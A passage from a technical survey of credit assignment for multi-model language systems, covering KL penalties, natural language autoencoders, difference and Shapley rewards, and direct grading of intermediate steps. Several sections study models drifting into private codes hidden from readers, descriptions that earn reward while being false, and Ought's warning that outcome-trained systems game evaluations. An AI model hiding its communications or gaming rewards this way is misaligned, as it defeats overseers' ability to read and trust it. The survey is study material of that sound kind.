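Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. They first trained a solver for correctness and froze it. They then trained a translator to rewrite each solution so that a small verifier could check it, and penalized the translator if it changed the final answer. The solver's answers were correct on 57.0% of problems and the translator's on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained with Kirchner and colleagues' method.

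That model had to write its proof without reasoning first, which may explain part of its low score. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. The translator also had to preserve only the answer, which it did 99.8% of the time, so the proof people read may not reflect how the solver reached that answer.

Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that any limit on language drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. They study a single model that writes its reasoning and then an answer, and measure drift as the average KL divergence between human writing and the model's output. They also prove that rewarding only correct answers allows unlimited drift, while training on fixed examples keeps drift below a finite bound.

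The last proof has less to do with readability than it seems to, because its measure of drift includes the answer as well as the reasoning. People occasionally get 2 + 2 wrong, so a model that never did would have infinite drift, even if it reasoned in ordinary English. The proof also doesn't establish how much a given limit on drift reduces accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, limiting drift raised the final score.

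### Descriptions rewarded by reconstruction

The most detailed recent evidence comes from models that describe another model's internal activity. As a language model reads each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model, the verbaliser, to describe an activation $h$ in words. A second model, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description $z$ alone. The verbaliser's reward is

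$$r = -\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction. This is a utility reward, and the reconstructor trains at the same time, so the two models are free to develop a private code.

In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on readable summaries before reinforcement learning and added a KL penalty. The later systems' reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the activations, and their descriptions remained recognisable English, although the quality of the writing declined steadily.

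To look for a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased finished descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, then gave the new versions to the reconstructor. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, and this drop in quality didn't grow during training. This is good evidence that the reconstructor relied mainly on the ordinary content of the descriptions.

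The intermediate messages often contained false claims. For the system that describes Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with only 24% of claims about specific details. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same during training.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained two systems on a 7-billion-parameter model to test how much the reward depends on truth, one starting from ordinary summaries and one from deliberately false statements. The first accounted for 70% of the variance and the second for 68%, although 99.3% of the second system's claims were implausible. In the first system, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

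A few true words may account for most of a description's reward. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and a system trained to write only about the end of the text still reached 67%. The reward did remove useless text. When the starting summaries all ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the verbaliser dropped it within 100 training steps, because descriptions had a length limit and the sentence carried no information about the activation.

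Denamganaï measured what a reader can learn from such descriptions. For conversations with each of two models, a judge had to pick a true account from a set that included false ones with one or two altered claims. Scores were scaled so that 0% is the score with mismatched evidence and 100% is perfect. The judge scored 12% for one model and about 25% for the other when it read the descriptions, compared with 92–100% when it read the conversation itself. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation an account came from than for spotting altered claims. This fits the reward, which never involves comparing a true account with a similar false one.

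More training can make the descriptions less useful while the reward rises. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that results on all their tests improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written or which technique a model had used on a mathematics problem.

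### What each safeguard preserves

| Safeguard | What it helps preserve | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for departing from the original model | The original model's habits of wording | A few useful changes of meaning, and any faults the original had |
| Rewriting messages before they are read | Claims that survive a paraphrase | False or misleading claims |
| Varying the reader | Wording that different readers can use | Weaknesses that the readers share |
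| Separate truth check | Accuracy of the claims a judge can verify | Vagueness, and claims nobody can check |

A KL penalty discourages messages written entirely in a private code but may permit a few odd words. In its usual form, it subtracts from a message's reward the penalty's weight times the logarithm of how many times more probable training has made the message. Suppose the original model would write "punk" for "child" once in 10,000 times, and training makes it certain. With a weight of 0.01, the penalty is $0.01 \times \ln 10{,}000$, or about 0.09. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, the substitution increases the total reward when it raises the downstream success rate by more than about 9 percentage points. Ten such substitutions in one message would incur a penalty of about 0.92, nearly the whole reward for a right answer.

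Paraphrasing every message during training would remove the reward for any code that depends on exact wording, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased messages only as a test after training. A faithful paraphrase also keeps false claims, and it might keep slanted wording, for example by changing "punk" to "young delinquent" instead of restoring "child".

Giving the messages to a different reader can reveal a convention that a paraphrase would preserve. Denamganaï gave the verbaliser's descriptions to a reconstructor that had never trained with it. In one of the two systems, the new reconstructor did as well as the verbaliser's own partner. In the other, the partner did better on some tests, which suggests that the pair had developed a private convention. Sullivan and Koller found that training runs with the same starting model and data drifted in different ways, which also supports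 using a reader from a different run.

Two projects reward a model for reasoning that another model can use to reach the right answer. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) cuts the reasoning off at a random point, between 30% and 90% of the way through, and gives a reward if another model can continue it to the right answer. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) trains a model to predict which image people prefer. A second, frozen model (the listener) reads the reasoning without the final answer, and half the main reward depends on the probability it then gives to the correct image. Accuracy on unfamiliar data improved significantly. Neither design checks whether the reasoning is true.

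Readability also depends on which model reads the messages. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, a verifier as large as the prover led to accurate but hard-to-read solutions, while a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) tests whether agents apply the same terms to the same events, and restricts them to terms on which they rarely disagree. The restriction cut disagreement by 51% among fine-tuned language models, although agents that agree could still use a word differently from people.

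Only a truth check directly rewards accurate claims. Bazzani and Mossing added one for the last 50 training steps. A judge model read the original text and several possible continuations, then scored each description's accuracy. Claims that the judge could check became substantially more accurate. The only clear loss was that the descriptions became worse at identifying concepts the researchers had added to the activations.

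When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a text about a Korean-language event at Cornell, the system trained without the penalty wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the system trained with it referred to a "likely university setting". The shorter check largely avoided this problem. But its judge neither rewarded nor penalised claims about the model's inner state, which the text can't confirm and which auditors most want to know about.

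## How do counterfactual and Shapley methods divide the credit?

A team of components may have only one final score to learn from. Counterfactual methods compare that score with the score the team would have got without a component's contribution, while Shapley methods divide the team's gain into shares that add up to the whole. Subtracting a counterfactual score usually changes only how noisy the training updates are, but using Shapley shares can change what a component learns to do.

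### Ideas from before language models

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the counterfactual approach to the difference rewards of Wolpert and Tumer (2001). Each agent earns the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received without that agent. If $a_i$ is agent $i$'s action, $a_{-i}$ the other agents' actions and $c_i$ a default action, the difference reward is

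$$D_i = R(a_i, a_{-i}) - R(c_i, a_{-i})$$

An agent's credit measures how much it improves the result over a default, which might be doing nothing or handing the job to an untrained model. A weaker default therefore makes the agent look more valuable.

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced a method called COMA, which compares an action with the agent's own average behaviour instead of a fixed default. A value function that sees every agent's action predicts the team's reward, $Q$. COMA then subtracts the average prediction over all the actions that agent $i$ might have taken, given what it has observed, $h_i$:

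$$A_i = Q(a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q(a_i', a_{-i})$$

According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), the subtraction is meant to reduce noise and remove the part of the prediction due to the other agents. In small StarCraft battles where each agent controls one unit, COMA learned faster and finished with better results than other methods of its type.

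Holding the other agents' actions fixed makes sense when agents act at the same time. In a chain of language models, however, the solver writes its answer after reading the plan. Holding that answer fixed would give every plan zero credit, so the later components have to run again for each alternative plan. COMA's baseline also averages over every possible action, but a language model has too many possible messages to list, so the average has to be estimated from a few samples. When the sampled messages share a context, the average reward that GRPO subtracts is such an estimate, so a utility reward with that baseline is already a form of counterfactual credit.

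Value decomposition learns each agent's share from data instead of running counterfactuals. Value decomposition networks (VDN) predict the team's reward as a sum of one term per agent. QMIX allows other combinations, provided that raising one agent's term never lowers the prediction:

$$\text{VDN: } Q_{\text{team}} = \sum_i Q_i \qquad\qquad \text{QMIX: } Q_{\text{team}} = f(Q_1, \dots, Q_n), \quad \frac{\partial f}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0$$

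*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that this condition is hard to justify for language, because a message's effect depends so much on its context. A critique that says "line 3" when the error is in line 4 misleads an ordinary solver but helps one that has learned to swap the two line numbers. QMIX can't represent both cases, since it needs one ranking of the critiques that holds whatever the solver does.

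The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games. Let $v(C)$ be the average score when only the components in a group $C$ do their jobs and defaults stand in for the rest. With a set $N$ of $n$ components, component $i$'s share is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

The Shapley value treats the components as if they joined the team one at a time. It credits each one with the rise in the score when it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining.

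### One planner and one solver

Suppose a planner P and a solver S can each be replaced by a default model. The system succeeds 20% of the time with defaults in both roles, 30% with only P, 50% with only S and 80% with both P and S.

The planner's difference reward is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the solver's is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The Shapley value averages how much each role raises the score over the two orders in which they can join. The planner raises it by 0.1 if it joins first and by 0.3 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.2. The solver raises it by 0.3 if it joins first and by 0.5 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.4.

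| Method | Planner | Solver | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Difference reward | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the total gain, which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The planner adds 0.1 by itself and the solver adds 0.3, so the remaining 0.2 comes from their working well together. Difference rewards give that 0.2 to both of them, while the Shapley value gives each of them half. (It is a coincidence that the difference rewards add up to the final score here.)

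VDN's sum can't fit these four scores exactly, because it has no term for how well the planner and solver work together. Its closest fit, with the four cases weighted equally, gives the planner a contribution of 0.2 and the solver 0.4. These match the Shapley values, but every predicted score is off by 0.05. QMIX can fit the scores, since each component helps whether or not the other is present.

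### Which credits change what a component learns?

The difference reward and the shared reward usually train the planner towards the same goal, even though they look quite different in the table. As with a gain reward, the subtracted score is an ordinary baseline, provided it doesn't depend on the component's own message. Suppose half the planner's plans are good and lead to success 90% of the time, while the other half lead to success 70% of the time. The shared reward averages 0.9 for good plans and 0.7 for bad ones. The difference reward gives 0.4 and 0.2, and a COMA-style baseline gives +0.1 and −0.1. The gap between good and bad plans is 0.2 in all three. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that removing an agent instead of comparing its messages shifts all the credits at one decision point by the same amount, which leaves their order unchanged. The shift differs between decision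 points, so it does affect comparisons between different agents' credits.

The Shapley value is different because some of its terms describe a team that doesn't exist. The planner's share is

$$\phi_P = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(PS) - v(S)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(P) - v(\varnothing)\big]$$

The planner's text affects $v(PS)$ and $v(P)$, so training on this share gives equal weight to success with the real solver and success with the default one. Suppose the planner starts writing plans that spell out most of the solution. The default solver's success rate rises from 30% to 60%, but the real solver's falls from 80% to 75%. The planner's Shapley value rises from 0.2 to 0.325, even though the planner and real solver together now succeed less often.

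The problem grows with the size of the team. The full team has a weight of $1/n$ in the formula, so in a ten-component system, nine tenths of the weight is on teams where defaults have replaced at least one other component. A designer who expects to swap partners later may want a planner that works with many solvers, but that is a different goal from getting the highest score now. The problem disappears if the default solver never returns an answer, because $v(P)$ is then zero for every plan and the planner's Shapley value is half its difference reward.

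### Free-riding and lazy agents

A shared reward allows free-riding but doesn't necessarily encourage it. Suppose a planner sometimes writes a plan and sometimes writes nothing, and the solver succeeds 80% of the time with a plan and 50% without one. When the planner writes nothing, it still gets full credit half the time. But it gets credit more often when it writes a plan, so over many runs training favours writing plans, though the undeserved rewards slow learning down.

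A harder case is when one component already does all the work. If the planner solves the problem itself, what a second agent writes barely affects the score, so that agent has little to learn from. A difference reward would be fairer, because it would give the second agent about zero instead of the full score. But it wouldn't supply the missing learning signal, because its expected gradient is the same as the full score's.

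Zhang and colleagues traced this kind of decline in their planner and reasoner and called it a case of "lazy agents". They blocked the model's attention to one agent's message and measured how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both agents' messages affected the predictions. During training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. Prompting the trained agents to avoid trivial replies raised accuracy on MATH500 by only 1.2 points.

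Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Dr. MAMR, stops dividing each run's update by its number of turns. It also gives each message a bonus for its influence on the next one, and lets the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again. They call the influence measure "Shapley-inspired" because it averages over similar messages from different runs, but it doesn't compare coalitions. Because it measures influence rather than benefit, a misleading message can earn as large a bonus as a helpful one.

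With a 7-billion-parameter model, the untrained pair averaged 50.2% accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, the pair trained with the shared reward 52.0%, and the pair trained with Dr. MAMR 58.4%. A single model trained alone reached 55.1%, so adding a second agent under the shared reward lowered accuracy. On the four benchmarks used for the ablation, removing the influence bonus lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 10.0 points, and restoring the division by turns lowered it by 1.6 to 7.5. Correcting this flaw in the update formula therefore mattered nearly as much as adding the influence bonus.

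### Counterfactual credit for a thinker and a solver

Li and colleagues tested a difference reward in CCPO (Counterfactual Credit for Policy Optimization). A thinker agent writes reasoning, and a solver agent reads it and gives the final answer. For each problem, the system makes four runs with both agents and four with the solver alone. The thinker's credit is the score of a joint run minus the score of a solo run.

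Removing the solver would leave no answer, so the solver needs a different reward. CCPO puts the joint and solo scores on the same scale and gives the solver a weighted average of the two. The joint score gets more weight when the thinker has been helpful in the past. This average resembles the solver's Shapley value, which also rewards the solver for doing well without the thinker.

Li and colleagues prove that the thinker's credit leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided the solo run doesn't depend on what the thinker wrote. Their set-up meets this condition because the solver answers afresh from the problem alone. They also prove that the credit reduces noise if the solo score is closer to the ideal baseline than zero is. But they compare it with a shared reward that has no baseline, and GRPO already has one.

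The noise in an update is roughly proportional to the average square of the reward after subtracting the baseline. In the earlier example, with a joint success rate of 80% and a solo rate of 50%, that average is 0.80 with no baseline. Subtracting the score of one solo run reduces it to 0.50, while subtracting the average joint score reduces it to 0.16. Subtracting the solo score and then the average difference between joint and solo scores gives 0.41, because the solo score also varies randomly. If a thinker's reward is already compared with its own average, adding solo runs would therefore make the signal about two and a half times as noisy.

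*Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) addresses this extra noise by using the same downstream randomness in the real and counterfactual runs. If the solver succeeds with the plan whenever it would have succeeded alone, the figure of 0.41 drops to 0.21, which is still worse than 0.16. With a solo success rate of 70%, it would be 0.09, so shared randomness helps most when the plan seldom changes the result. In practice, two runs of a language model soon produce different text, and the same random numbers may then have quite different effects.

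Li and colleagues trained on 7,500 competition problems and compared CCPO with a shared reward. The table gives accuracy on two tests:

| Model | MATH500, shared | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

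CCPO scored higher in 13 of the 18 comparisons across five tests. The gains on MATH500 are between 5 and 11 problems out of 500, and AMC23 has only 40 problems, so each one counts for 2.5 points. Each model was trained once per method, and the comparison doesn't adjust for CCPO's extra solver runs. When a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model was trained with a different algorithm, CCPO scored 84.4% on MATH500, compared with 87.0% for the shared reward. These results are compatible with a small benefit or none.

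The thinker may not have contributed much. When Li and colleagues removed the thinker after training, MATH500 accuracy fell by 4.6 points for the smallest model, but by only 1.4 points for the Llama model and 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Leaving out one worker at a time

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies a similar idea to larger teams. Its system, SHARP, has a planner that hands subtasks to workers, which search the web or run code. All the roles share one 8-billion-parameter model. To calculate a worker's credit, the training program hides that worker's output, has the planner answer again, and subtracts the new score from the original one. SHARP leaves out only one worker at a time and never evaluates smaller teams, so this credit is a difference reward, although the paper presents it as an approximation to the Shapley value.

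The distinction matters when workers duplicate each other. Suppose two workers find the same fact, and the planner can't answer without it. Hiding either report alone leaves the answer right, so each worker's difference reward is zero, but its Shapley value is ½. In SHARP's measurements after training, 13.0% of worker calls helped and 4.4% did harm. The other 83% made no difference, but this group could include useful calls that duplicated each other.

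A worker's full reward is 0.9 times the final score, plus 0.9 times its credit, plus a small reward for valid tool calls. If the score without the worker were a proper baseline, the first two parts would have the same expected gradient as 1.8 times the final score, and GRPO would remove the factor of 1.8. The worker credit could then only reduce noise.

SHARP keeps the other agents' interactions when it hides a worker's output, so the result may not be a proper baseline. Suppose the first worker discovers that a town is in Pecos County, and the planner then asks a second worker which county borders Pecos County. Hiding the first report leaves the county's name in the second request, so the planner may still answer correctly. If it does, the first worker gets no credit for an essential discovery. Rerunning everything after the missing report would avoid this but take more compute.

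The planner's credit changes the objective because it favours plans with a single point of failure. It is proportional to the average credit of the planner's workers, with negative credits counted as zero. A planner that sends one worker to find a vital fact gets credit for it, but a planner that sends two to find it, as a cross-check, gets none.

SHARP trained on 5,975 questions from MuSiQue. The ablation gives test accuracy with each part of the credit:

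| Extra credit | MuSiQue accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.00 |
| Planner only | 47.60 |
| Workers only | 48.00 |
| Both | 50.76 |

The combined gain of 3.76 points is more than twice the sum of the separate gains, and the paper attributes the excess to the roles improving together. But the test set has 200 questions, so the combined gain is about seven or eight questions and the excess is about four. SHARP averaged 32.6% over four benchmarks, compared with 30.8% for the strongest rival, a planner-worker system trained with a shared reward. The paper's headline gain of 14% over multi-agent systems is relative and averaged over rivals, including an untrained one.

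Calculating the credit for every worker raised the time per training batch from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained system used fewer tokens per question, about 8,300 instead of 9,100. A plausible reason is that the credit exposes useless calls. In a heavily used system, the token savings could outweigh the extra training time.

Any fault in the checker also carries over to counterfactual credit. In one of the paper's examples, a worker counts as harmful for correctly reporting that Virginia's governor in 1781 belonged to no formal party.

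### Credits that add up

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes using full Shapley values and then dividing each agent's share among its messages. The paper is theoretical and includes no experiments.

When a run succeeds, the method replays it with different groups of agents, using defaults in place of the missing ones, and calculates each agent's Shapley value $\phi_i$. A judge then labels each of the agent's messages +1 if it furthered the agent's overall contribution, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against it. If the agent wrote $k$ messages, with labels $s_t$ and an average label of $\bar{s}$, message $t$ earns

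$$r_t = \phi_i \left( \frac{1}{k} + \lambda\,(s_t - \bar{s}) \right)$$

where $\lambda$ controls how much the labels matter. For example, let the solver's share be 0.4, its four messages have labels +1, 0, 0 and −1, and $\lambda$ be 0.25. The messages earn 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which add up to 0.4. A judge's mistake can therefore move credit between one agent's messages but can't create any. This also addresses credit over time, which most of the other methods leave alone.

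The shares add up to the system's gain over a team made entirely of defaults. Yang and colleagues say they add up to the system's score, which is true only if the default team scores zero. In the planner-solver example, the system scores 0.8 and the default team scores 0.2, so the shares total 0.6.

Failed runs have no score to divide, so the method looks for the first message that put the run off track and trains the model to prefer a better alternative. It finds the message by binary search, checking whether the run was still on track halfway through and then repeating the check on the earlier or later half. This works if a run stays off track after its first error. But the method is also meant to reward agents that repair errors, and after a repair, the search could miss the first error and find a later one.

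Full Shapley values require a score for every possible group of agents: 8 groups for three agents and 1,024 for ten. Sampling random orders in which agents join the group reduces the number of scores to roughly the number of sampled orders times the number of agents. Even leaving out one agent at a time takes as many extra evaluations as there are agents, according to Zhang's survey of credit assignment. Yang and colleagues themselves think Shapley values are better suited to occasional calibration than to early training.

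It is also unclear why the components' credits should add up to the team's reward. That rule makes sense for dividing money, because a team can't pay out more than it earned, but training has no such limit. Difference rewards count the benefit of teamwork twice and still give the correct expected gradient. Subtracting a group average makes a component's credits sum to zero over the group.

### When does the choice of credit matter?

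When the trainer can average several runs for each of several messages from the same context, it can compare the messages directly by their utility rewards. A run without the component adds nothing to that comparison, so the compute is better used for more messages or more runs per message.

The evidence for this approach is stronger than for CCPO or SHARP. Chen and colleagues ranked alternative messages in a two-agent system by their average score over four runs, then compared the ranking with one based on 16 separate runs. The rank correlation was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two independent 16-run rankings. A value function trained on the same runs reached 0.29. Training with the averaged scores gave accuracy on MATH500 8.3 points higher than the better of two rival methods, across five training runs.

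Difference rewards become more useful when the messages being compared don't share a context. In SHARP, two runs of the same question may give their workers different subtasks, so a group average mixes the quality of a worker's report with the difficulty of its subtask and the quality of the plan. A difference reward compares the same run with and without one report, keeping the plan and the other reports the same. Sampling several reports from the point where the worker started gives a cleaner comparison but takes longer.

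The choice also matters if the designer changes the credit before using it. SHARP, for example, ignores negative values for the planner. Shifting every message's score by the same amount is harmless unless a rule treats positive and negative scores differently.

Comparing a component's messages can't show whether the component is worth having. Suppose the solver succeeds 75% of the time after one plan, 65% after another, and 80% with no plan. An averaged utility reward is correctly higher for the first plan, but only a run without the planner shows that the system would do better without it. Li and colleagues report pairings in which the solver did better alone. An orchestrator that can skip the planner could learn this from an ordinary utility reward, because skipping would be one of the options it compares.

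## When is it better to grade the intermediate output directly?

The utility reward, counterfactual methods and Shapley methods all start from the final score, while a direct reward does not. Direct grading works best when the final score doesn't exist or hides the component's mistakes, and there is a reliable way to check the message. Without a reliable check, the grade can rise while the messages get no more useful.

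### A wrong verdict and a right answer

In *MarsRL*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) trained one 30-billion-parameter model to play three roles in solving mathematics problems. A solver writes a solution, a verifier approves it or reports errors, and a corrector revises rejected solutions. If the verifier wrongly rejects a correct solution and the corrector still ends with the right answer, a shared reward reinforces the verifier's mistake.

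A false alarm about a correct solution may, by chance, score as well as approval. If the corrector keeps the right answer after 90% of false alarms, a false alarm has a utility of 0.9, compared with 1 for approval. Four false alarms about the same solution would all end in the right answer 66% of the time, which hides the difference, but averaging over more corrections would reveal it. More rollouts don't help if the corrector always restores the right answer, because approval and false alarm then both have a utility of 1, even though the false alarm wastes compute and could do harm with a weaker corrector.

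Liu and colleagues reward each role separately. The solver and the corrector earn a reward if their answers match the answer key, and the verifier earns one if its verdict on the solution is correct. The training program can use each output immediately instead of waiting for the end of a run that may reach 320,000 tokens. But the verifier's reward depends only on its verdict, so a verifier that rejects a wrong solution for the wrong reason still earns full reward. Critique-RL addresses this by also rewarding the revision.

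The table gives accuracy on AIME 2025 and on BeyondAIME, a second set of competition problems:

| Roles trained | AIME 2025, solver alone | AIME 2025, full system | BeyondAIME, solver alone | BeyondAIME, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 85.6 | 64.9 | 63.3 |
| Solver | 89.5 | 90.8 | 67.3 | 66.0 |
| Verifier and corrector | 90.4 | 91.7 | 69.0 | 71.1 |
| All three | 91.1 | 93.3 | 70.2 | 73.8 |

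The paper's main reported gain on AIME 2025, from 86.5% to 93.3%, is the difference between the untrained solver alone and the trained three-role system. Much of that gain comes from a better solver. Verification and correction lowered accuracy by 0.9 points before training and raised it by 2.2 points afterwards.

No experiment replaces the separate rewards with a shared one. The ablations vary which roles train and which outputs the next role receives, so they can't show how much the rewards contributed. The trained verifier and corrector raised the accuracy of a different solver, DeepSeek V3.1, from 86.2% to 91.2% on AIME 2025. That is about what the trained model scores by itself, so the corrector may simply have solved the problems again. On BeyondAIME the combination reached 74.1%, better than either model alone.

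### Grading without an answer key

Most questions companies' agents receive have no answer key. *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (Li, Hu and Wang, 2025) describes training an agent at Tencent for such questions. The agent's planner gathers information with a search tool and a code tool, and its summariser writes the answer. In their method, RLTR, a judge model assesses several times whether the planner's tool calls were complete enough for the question. The reward is the share of positive judgements, minus penalties for repeated or faulty calls.

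The main comparison is with a model that learned to plan and answer together, rewarded by a judge's verdict on the final answer. With 8-billion-parameter models, RLTR's tool use was complete on 54.5% of the harder test questions, compared with 44.4% for the joint version. RLTR is trained for complete tool use, so accuracy on 855 other questions with known answers is better evidence. RLTR, using an untrained summariser, got 51.6% of these right, compared with 45.2% for the joint version. RLTR already led by 3.0 points before reinforcement learning, because its earlier fine-tuning covered only planning. Reinforcement learning then added 7.2 points to RLTR and 3.8 to the joint version. As with *DecomposeR*, the two versions differ in what the model learns to do as well as in the reward.

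Li and colleagues also checked both rewards against human labels for 925 runs. Judging the tool calls agreed with the labels 74.6% of the time, and judging the answer agreed 65.3% of the time. This is weaker support for judging the tool calls than it seems. If the reported F1 scores (84.6 for tool calls and 76.2 for answers) treat correct runs as the positive class, they imply that judging the tool calls correctly rejected only about 42 runs, compared with about 91 for judging the answer. In that case, judging the tool calls agreed with the labels more often because it accepted more of the good runs, even though it missed more of the bad ones.

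### Grading the steps of a run

Direct grades can also help with credit over time. *TRIAGE* (2026) trains a single agent that acts through searches, clicks and commands. A judge model reads each action along with up to five actions on either side, without being told whether the run succeeded, and gives it one of four labels. Each label has a fixed value:

- **Decisive progress (1):** the action completes a necessary part of the task.
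- **Useful exploration (0.5):** it reveals relevant information.
- **No progress (−0.1):** it changes nothing but does no harm.
- **Regression (−0.5):** it does damage or needlessly repeats an earlier action.

The program multiplies the label's value by 0.2 or 0.4, depending on the task, and adds the result to the run's GRPO advantage. If three of four runs succeed, each successful run gets an advantage of +0.58. With a weight of 0.2, a harmful action in one of those runs gets +0.48 and a decisive one gets +0.78, before a final rescaling across the batch, so the run's outcome still matters more than the label. If all four runs succeed or all four fail, only the labels distinguish their actions.

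The table shows success rates for a 7-billion-parameter model on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), question answering with search (Search-QA) and online shopping (WebShop):

| Version | ALFWorld | Search-QA | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 79.6 | 43.3 | 70.1 |
| Outcome plus one progress score per action | 84.8 | 45.9 | 72.1 |
| Labels, no penalty for regression | 81.4 | 46.7 | 73.1 |
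| Labels, no bonus for exploration | 85.8 | 47.5 | 75.5 |
| Full method | 87.5 | 48.1 | 77.2 |
| Full method with a weaker judge | 76.8 | 45.0 | 65.4 |

The ALFWorld and WebShop figures are averages over ten training runs, while the Search-QA figures come from one run each. The progress-score version used the same judge, so the labels contributed more than extra feedback. The penalty for regression mattered most.

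The weaker judge was the same model answering without reasoning first. On a sample of human-labelled actions, its F1 score for finding regressions in successful runs was 29.2, compared with 86.1 with reasoning. Training with this judge gave worse results than plain GRPO on two of the three tasks, so a direct grade can do more harm than leaving the credit coarse.

### Learning which messages help

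Instead of writing down what makes a message good, a designer can learn it from the system's results. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, do this for systems whose components may have adjustable prompts, weights or settings. Each component $k$ has a local reward $r_k$, which a language model computes from the component's input $x_k$ and its message. The local reward should rank messages in the same order as their expected final scores:

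$$r_k(x_k, m) \ge r_k(x_k, m') \;\implies\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid x, m] \ge \mathbb{E}[R \mid x, m']$$

The right-hand side is the same as $U(m) \ge U(m')$. A local reward is therefore a learned estimate of which message has the higher utility, and using it doesn't require running the rest of the system. The method works as follows:

1. Run the system up to one component and sample two messages for the same input.
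2. Finish the run several times from each message to see which has the higher average final score.
3. Train the local reward to score that message higher.
4. Pick a component at random and adjust it to raise its local reward, using reinforcement learning for weights and search methods for prompts or settings.
5. Keep the change only if it raises the final score on a small validation set.
6. Collect a few new comparisons and update the local rewards, since the change may have altered which messages help.

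Step 5 matters because a local reward can rank every pair correctly and still favour a worse system. Suppose switching from detailed to terse messages raises the success rate from 40% to 50% on half the inputs and lowers it from 90% to 50% on the other half. A local reward that gives terse messages 1 and detailed messages 0 on the first half, and terse messages 0.5 and detailed messages 0.6 on the second, ranks both pairs correctly. But the terse style has a higher average reward (0.75 against 0.3) and a lower success rate (50% against 65%).

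Wu and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, using a similar number of system runs for the main rival methods:

| Task and measure | Before optimisation | Best rival method | OPTIMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation (accuracy) | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions (accuracy) | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical retrieval (rank-based score) | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Multi-step questions (F1) | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
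| Code generation (pass rate) | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

The paper reports an average relative gain of 11.92% over the best baseline, but for two of the tasks that figure doesn't use the strongest alternative in the results. Using the strongest alternative lowers the average to about 10.6%. On product recommendation, the best alternative was a policy gradient method that sampled downstream results, which is the closest comparison with a utility reward. It needed more than three times as much data as the paper's method, but its results varied by about 2.7 points between runs, as much as the gap between the two methods.

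The experiments also tested whether an ordinary prompted judge could replace the learned rewards. GPT-4o received 20 examples and then scored pairs of messages. It gave the higher score to the more useful message 49.5% of the time on average, no better than guessing. The learned rewards did so 78.0% of the time, ranging from 65.3% on medical questions to 90.6% on code. A designer who plans to use a prompted judge should first test its grades against downstream results.

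### Keeping later rewards away from earlier steps

Safety is also an argument for direct grades, even when utility rewards give better scores. In *The spectrum* (2022), the research organisation Ought recommends judging each part of a system by whether it does its own job properly, an approach called process supervision. Ought argues that outcomes arrive too late to train on for tasks such as long-term forecasting, and that a capable system trained on outcomes will eventually find ways to get a good evaluation without doing what people want.

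Ought also predicted role drift, where training all the parts on one overall score almost always improves that score but changes what the parts do until nobody can interpret them separately. Ought's example is MuZero, a game-playing system with a component that looks like a model of the world. That component is trained only to help choose good moves, so it doesn't have to represent the game in a way people can understand. Ought places a search system between process and outcome supervision if it learns to write queries from ratings of the final answer (a utility reward).

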